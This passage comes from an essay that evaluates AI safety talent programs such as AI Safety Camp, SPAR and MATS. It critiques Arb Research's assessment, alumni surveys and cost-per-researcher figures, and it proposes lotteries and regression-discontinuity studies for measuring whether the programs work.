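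A program twice as good at finding these rare projects would still have none in 58% of its editions, compared with 76% for the first program. One disappointing edition is therefore weak evidence of which kind of program produced it. But the organisers of a bad program can always use the same uncertainty to say that the next great project is about to arrive. After ten editions, AI Safety Camp has at least one clear success, in goal misgeneralization, but it is an open question whether it has produced enough others like it.

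Paper counts are also an unreliable measure in AI safety because many researchers don't bother with journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that moves too fast for traditional peer review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that people who expect extremely capable AI within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". Counting only peer-reviewed papers would miss useful work by such people, but widening the count to include everything would add a lot that isn't useful.

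### What blind grading would add

During the 2024 argument, Ellen suggested that somebody read the camp's posts and judge their quality. Kwa said he had neither the time nor the expertise, since the posts covered so many subjects. He compared only the post on soft optimisation with his own work, and he knew who had written it.

Blind grading would be fairer. Organisers could take 20 results each from AI Safety Camp, SPAR, Apart and a full-time fellowship, remove the names, and have two experts read each result. At three hours per reading, this would take 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work. That is a lot to ask of people who are already short of time, but less than the 520 hours one volunteer team of four spends on a project.

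Graders should say whether the main claim is correct, whether it is new, whether they would use or build on the work, and whether they would have wanted a colleague to spend a month on it. A single score out of ten would hide the difference between a careful experiment that nobody needs and a rough idea that several people would like to pursue. The study should also include projects that produced nothing public, such as any that disappeared from the 2025 list, and score them as zero.

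Having two readers grade the work would show how far experts agree. If their grades hardly match, nobody should be confident that one program's research is better than another's. This could easily happen, given that MATS's reviewers were poor at predicting which research plans would lead to papers. Finished work should be easier to judge than a plan, but no one has tested this for volunteer programs.

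A random sample would often miss the most important result. Experts could instead spend 15 minutes on every project and read only the most promising ones in full. For the 27 projects from 2025, the first stage would take each reader about seven hours. AI reviewers could help find errors, as they did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but people would still need to judge whether each project's research question was worth asking.

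Blinding won't be perfect, because experts will recognise some of the papers and may guess that a polished one came from a fellowship. They may also fail to see why a result matters until other people start using it, so the programs should have the same projects graded again two or three years later. Later grading would also include work finished after a program ends, such as the NeurIPS paper from the first AI Safety Camp.

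## How well the programs recruit researchers

Linda Linsefors argues that most of AI Safety Camp's value comes from what participants learn. If she is right, judging the camp fairly requires tracking them after they leave. The most serious attempt to do this is a 2024 assessment by Arb Research, a consultancy paid by the organisers. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote it, thought the quality of alignment research was too hard to judge, so they tried to count the people who became researchers because of the camp.

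### Arb's count

Arb surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied. Those camps all took place online, long enough ago for participants to have published something since.

Arb found that 21 of the 101 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. It then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Arb thought Fabien Roger, who went on to the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, was typical of the eight.

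In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so 16.7% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb preferred an estimate of 7.9% and concluded, with 70% confidence, that a camp run in the same way would turn 5–10% of its participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

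Arb's range is about as wide as chance alone would make it. With 8 successes in 101 people, a 70% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 11%, and the more usual 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. The range therefore barely accounts for uncertainty about whether the camp caused the eight changes.

Counting publications also misses people. Rai Pokorny was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. Engineers can do useful safety work for years without publishing. Another participant, a 61-year-old novelist, came to help design a role-playing game about alignment and left with better arguments for his next book. But Arb counted publications on AI in general, so some of the 21 may have written nothing about safety.

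### The cost of a new researcher

Arb divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of new researchers it would produce. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants.

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

Arb's full range runs from $6,000 to $60,000, but its summary gives only the two middle figures, $12,000 and $30,000, which Remmelt and Linsefors also quoted in their appeal for funds. The lower figure combines the cheap camp with the low rate, and the higher figure combines the expensive camp with the high rate. A camp with more staff might well recruit more people, but Arb had no data on that.

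None of these figures include the participants' time. If 100 people each give 130 hours, the camp uses 13,000 hours to produce five to ten researchers, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $26,000 to $52,000 per researcher, which could easily exceed the cash cost. Most participants presumably got something for their hours, so the time wasn't all lost, but a camp that pays almost nobody will look cheap to a funder who counts only money.

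Arb compared its result with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which cost about $53,000 for a year of training and $80,000 for a year of research. It tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly better value than funding a typical existing project. But new researchers still need salaries. If the same funder pays $80,000 a year for ten years, the total is $800,000, and the cost of recruitment hardly matters. The value of recruiting someone then depends on whether their work is better than the weakest project the funder would otherwise have supported. If a university or a company pays the salary, the funder gets the research for free, as Arb points out.

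### People who would have come anyway

Arb had no comparison group. Many of the camp's participants were students or recent graduates, and some people at that stage publish their first paper within a few years without attending a program like this. Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed its help.

To correct for this, one would subtract the share of similar people who never attended a camp but made the same change. Nobody knows that share, but the estimate is very sensitive to it:

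| Similar non-participants who make the same change | Effect of the camp | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 2% | 5.9% | $10,000 | $51,000 |
| 4% | 3.9% | $15,000 | $77,000 |
| 6% | 1.9% | $31,000 | $156,000 |

Records from another program, BlueDot Impact's online introduction to AI alignment, give some idea of what to expect. *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 people who took the course. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety rose from 18 at the start to 123 later. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had already wanted such a career when they applied, and had tentative plans for getting one. The other 20 had shown no interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

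If the same proportion held for the 21 people who first published after AI Safety Camp, four of them would be new to the field, or about 4% of the 101, which is half of Arb's preferred figure. The true share could be even lower, because BlueDot's course was an introduction, while many camp participants had already been thinking about alignment for a year or more.

However, the 85 may have benefited too. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner, and entering the field a year earlier is part of the recruitment effect. When a commenter asked Holton to compare the camp with other programs, he settled on a 20% yearly discount, which makes research done next year worth a fifth less than research done now. Ten years of research is then worth about four and a half years done now, so four or five people who each start a year sooner are worth about as much as one person who would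 never have started. If the camp saved each of Arb's eight "nudged" respondents a year, that would add the equivalent of nearly two researchers to the four who called it pivotal.

### Who paid for the evaluation

When Thomas Kwa criticised the camp in January 2024, he objected that its organisers had commissioned Arb's report. Another commenter argued that people can rarely bring themselves to criticise a paying client, even one they never expect to work for again.

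Arb had ties to the camp beyond its contract. Both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had been participants. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal; Arb's report gives their number as four in one place and five in another. Remmelt Ellen agreed that the concern was valid, but said that he and Linsefors had asked for neutral research, and that Leech had stepped back and given the job to Holton, who had no link to the camp. The organisers and both directors could comment on the report before it was published.

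Any bias in Arb's report is more likely to be in the emphasis than in the data. Arb published the 1.6% and $60,000 figures as well as the more favourable ones, so a sceptic can build the case against the camp from the report. But its summary gives only the middle range of costs, and an evaluator with no client might have chosen differently.

Most programs have published less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviews what 17 programs had made public. The programs included AI Safety Camp, SPAR, Apart Research, MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

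Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect. The camp had trouble raising money and needed the evidence, while better-funded programs did not. He added that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Those investigations may be better than Arb's, but outsiders can't check them.

### How a part-time project changes a career

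In 2022, an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of the camp's participants and mentors about what they had got from it. Before the interviews, the researcher guessed that the camp was 35% about signalling (getting something to show an employer), 25% about the research itself and 15% about learning. Afterwards, the researcher changed the estimate to 35% testing fit, 30% signalling and 15% research. These percentages are one person's impressions, but Linsefors later said the description matched her own view very well.

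*Testing fit* means finding out whether you like the work and can do it. Participants told the interviewer that learning about themselves was often more valuable than learning about AI. Some decided that alignment research wasn't for them. A count of new researchers doesn't include this benefit. But if one of those people would otherwise have spent a year on a $53,000 training grant, the camp saved a funder more than the cost of a new researcher in Arb's middle range.

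Part of the benefit may be confidence. One early participant said the camp mainly gave them social encouragement to try, and guessed that about a quarter of their cohort had needed it. The same person thought encouragement would work far better in person. If so, the online camps that Arb studied would be less effective at providing it.

Participants also learn research skills, though apparently not much from mentors. The interviewees said mentors made little difference unless they put in a lot of hours, which most didn't. Teams made their own decisions and used the mentor as an occasional adviser and proofreader. The camp has since switched to project leads who work alongside the team, so newer participants may learn more from their lead.

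The median respondent to Arb's survey had been in touch with five people from the camp since it ended, and several had been in touch with 10 to 15. Two had started new collaborations with people they met there, on work unrelated to their camp projects. In early 2024, an employee of Apollo Research thought that four of the six people on its interpretability team had been to one of the camps.

A camp project can also help with job applications. Of the 20 people who answered Arb's question about this, 14 had listed the camp on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. A reference from the camp probably has limited value, because the hiring managers MATS interviewed put a lot of weight on knowing the referee.

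These routes often lead to another program before a job. One participant left their job, spent four months learning and working on an AI Safety Camp project, and started spending time with EleutherAI's online community because their mentors did. The participant then went through two stages of MATS and became an independent researcher. Both AI Safety Camp and MATS can reasonably count this person as a success.

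Two programs can also claim credit for the same organisation. The camp's organisers list two founders of Apollo Research among their alumni, while one founder told MATS that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Both programs may have been necessary, but a funder who adds up their claims will count Apollo twice. Such double counting could be common, because Chris Clay found that 21.5% of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships had attended at least one other.

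### How far to trust alumni surveys

The most complete data on alumni come from MATS, whose fellows are paid and work full-time. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, and 72 (46%) responded. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were researching it independently. Only 1.4% said they were working to make AI more capable.

The response rate matters because alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in the form. The survey's figure is 78%, but the true share is 36% if none of the non-respondents work on alignment and 90% if all of them do. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS now reports that 80% of alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, so the survey's figure is probably close. Arb's survey deserves much less trust because its response rate was only 10%.

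Alumni's jobs don't show what the program did for them. MATS also asked alumni about its effect on their publications, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS reported these two quite different answers as one figure. About a quarter said that MATS had brought a publication forward, 10% of them by more than six months. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

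In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggests that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That may be true of MATS, but motivation alone doesn't make someone a researcher. Nearly everyone at AI Safety Camp works unpaid, and fewer than half of the 101 people Arb tracked had published anything on AI.

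MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses, but didn't give a response rate. Asked how the program had helped, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS wrote that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but its own table contradicts this. The four counts are too close to rank reliably, and participants in a part-time program with unknown project leads may not benefit in the same proportions.

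Universities have faced the same difficulty for longer with undergraduate research programs. *Undergraduate research experiences* (Linn, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 60 studies of these programs. Students rated the programs highly, and many studies reported that participants were more likely to stay in science. But more than half of the studies relied on surveys or interviews in which students described their own gains, and Linn and colleagues judged the evidence weak.

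Later work has used better comparisons. Rodenbusch, Hernandez and colleagues (2016) studied a three-semester research program for new students at the University of Texas at Austin. They matched participants with students who had similar backgrounds but hadn't taken part. Students who completed all three semesters were more likely to graduate within six years and to earn a science or engineering degree, though their grades were no better. This is encouraging for alignment programs because it suggests that early research experience can keep people in a field. However, matching can't fully correct for motivation, and students who complete a three-semester program are probably more persistent than average.

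Participants can reliably report that they met a collaborator or put a project on their résumé, but they are much less able to judge what they would be doing now if the program had rejected them.

Kairos, which runs SPAR, used an AI agent to search for alumni of its programs who were working full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each one by hand. They found around 80 at organisations they considered core to the field, a count Kairos calls conservative. Searching instead of surveying is a sensible way to deal with alumni who don't reply. But the 80 come from all of Kairos's programs, including one for organisers of university groups, so SPAR's share is unknown.

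Kairos attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own efforts, partly because many of the people had attended no other organisation's programs, but they might have attended one if Kairos hadn't existed. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said that recent events, such as the release of Claude Mythos, had prompted their interest. People drawn by the news would have looked for a way into the field even without SPAR.

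### Can the field use more researchers?

Arb assumed that more alignment research is good and that the number of researchers is what matters most. It based the second assumption on a formula borrowed from the economics of growth:

Productivity of the field = number of researchers × effort × productivity of each × how well they are allocated to projects

Arb argued that the last three factors have limits (nobody can work more than 24 hours a day), while the number of researchers can keep growing. This is a good argument about economic growth over a century, but over the next few years, doubling each researcher's productivity would do as much as doubling their number, and alignment researchers are surely far from those limits. If a few people produce most of the value, the formula's average also doesn't show whether the camp's recruits include any of them, which is what a funder most wants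 to know.

The number of researchers is growing quickly without the volunteer programs' help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation give the same estimate and think the whole field has only a few thousand researchers. Some people will be counted twice because they attend two fellowships, but the newcomers could still equal a large part of the existing workforce. They will all need experienced supervisors, who are in short supply.

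When many qualified people apply for each job, placing someone in one adds less to the field than it seems to. Thomas-Walters explains that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose ten alumni of a program find research jobs, and five would have done so without it. If someone about as good would have filled four of the other five jobs, the program has added one researcher to the field. None of the 17 programs has published anything on whether equally good candidates would have filled the jobs its alumni took. To find out, a program would have to ask employers.

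An alumnus who founds an organisation doesn't take a post from another applicant, and may create several. The camp's organisers count at least 13 such alumni, whose organisations include Apollo Research, AI Standards Lab and Arb itself. An independent researcher with a grant doesn't take a post either, but does use money that could have supported someone else.

Kairos and Constellation think generalists are harder to find than researchers. They counted about 20 research fellowships but only seven for other kinds of work, and those seven would produce around 300 people in 2026. They expect smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the most talented tenth, and think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work. Kairos has since put more money and staff into training generalists, and MATS has opened a track for founders and organisers.

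Many people apply for non-research jobs, though few of them may be suitable. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects role. Experienced professionals trying to enter the field describe months-long hiring processes and questions that test their knowledge of the community instead of their ability to do the job. One commenter was astonished by the claim that nobody outside AI safety knows how to build a field, given that environmental and labour movements have been doing it for generations. If employers are overlooking good applicants, changing how employers hire will help more than training more people.

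Volunteer programs could spend less to help with this shortage than to help with research. AI Safety Camp already runs projects on advocacy and public communication, and each of its leads spends three months managing a team. Someone who does that well has shown some of what employers want from a research manager, even if the team's research produces nothing useful. Under Arb's method, that lead would count as a failure unless they published.

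### How to measure the effect

The simplest reliable test is a lottery. Each SPAR mentor could name two applicants they consider equally good for the last place on their team, and SPAR could toss a coin to choose between them. Two years later, SPAR would compare how many of the winners and the losers were working in alignment. The coin toss makes the two groups alike on average in talent and motivation, so a difference too large to be explained by chance would be the effect of the program.

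The study would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 21% of the winners published on AI, the share that Arb found, and 13% of the losers did. SPAR had more than 130 projects in spring 2026, so it could reach that number in three rounds with one pair per project. AI Safety Camp, with 27 projects a year, would need 13 years, so programs of its size would have to pool their results.

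Kidd has said that MATS won't hold a lottery because mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows, the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he doesn't want to risk even one weaker cohort with so little time left before very capable AI. These objections are weaker for volunteer programs. A mentor who can't tell which of two applicants is better loses nothing by tossing a coin, and SPAR's most popular projects must have many such pairs. Some applicants will still find a lottery unfair. One suggestion is to give applicants who lose the draw a certificate stating that they were good enough to be selected.

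A program that won't randomise can study its past admissions decisions instead. If it admitted everyone above a certain score, researchers can run a *regression discontinuity* study, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant who scored 71 is hardly better than one who scored 69, so if many more of the people just above the cut-off go on to work in alignment, the program is the likely reason. Thomas-Walters recommends this design because the scores already exist and much of the outcome data is public, on professional profiles and in conference proceedings. A program would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores this way.

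Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used this design to study grants for researchers in the Netherlands who had recently finished a PhD. Over the next eight years, people who had just made the cut-off won more than twice as much further research funding as those who had just missed it. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had caused this by helping the winners achieve more. Having won before seemed to help in itself, and people who missed out applied less often for later grants. Rejection from an alignment program might also discourage people. If it does, comparing participants with rejected applicants makes the program look better than it is, because some of those rejected would have done more if they had never applied.

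Not every program has a usable cut-off. SPAR and AI Safety Camp have no single score for applicants, because SPAR's mentors and AI Safety Camp's project leads each choose their own teams. In 2026, MATS ranked applicants to its largest track by a composite score and sent about the top 600 to the final stage. But it made only around 120 offers across all tracks, so applicants who reached that stage had at most a one-in-five chance of a place on average, and probably less if they only just reached it. The volunteer programs could do better by asking each mentor or lead to rank applicants, then comparing the last person admitted with the first one rejected.

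Rejected applicants may also still get into a program later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of its applicants in 2026 had applied before. At SPAR, a person rejected by one team can join another in the same round. If many of a comparison group later attend a similar program, the study will find a small effect even if such programs are very useful. That estimate is still the right one for a funder deciding whether to pay for one more program, but it doesn't show whether the field needs any of them.

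Both designs measure the effect on borderline applicants. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that the three best people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that comparisons of borderline applicants exclude them. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her reply is plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation, which can depend on meeting the right co-founder.

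The objection also assumes that programs can identify the best applicants. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some of the most important future researchers are among the borderline applicants, and a large enough study would include a few of them.

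A program studying its past decisions could bias the analysis towards the result it wants, or publish the result only if it liked it. Commenters on Thomas-Walters's proposal suggested that programs publish their definition of success and their method before anyone sees the data, and that the people who classify careers shouldn't know who attended. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database that could track applicants and participants across several programs if enough programs join.
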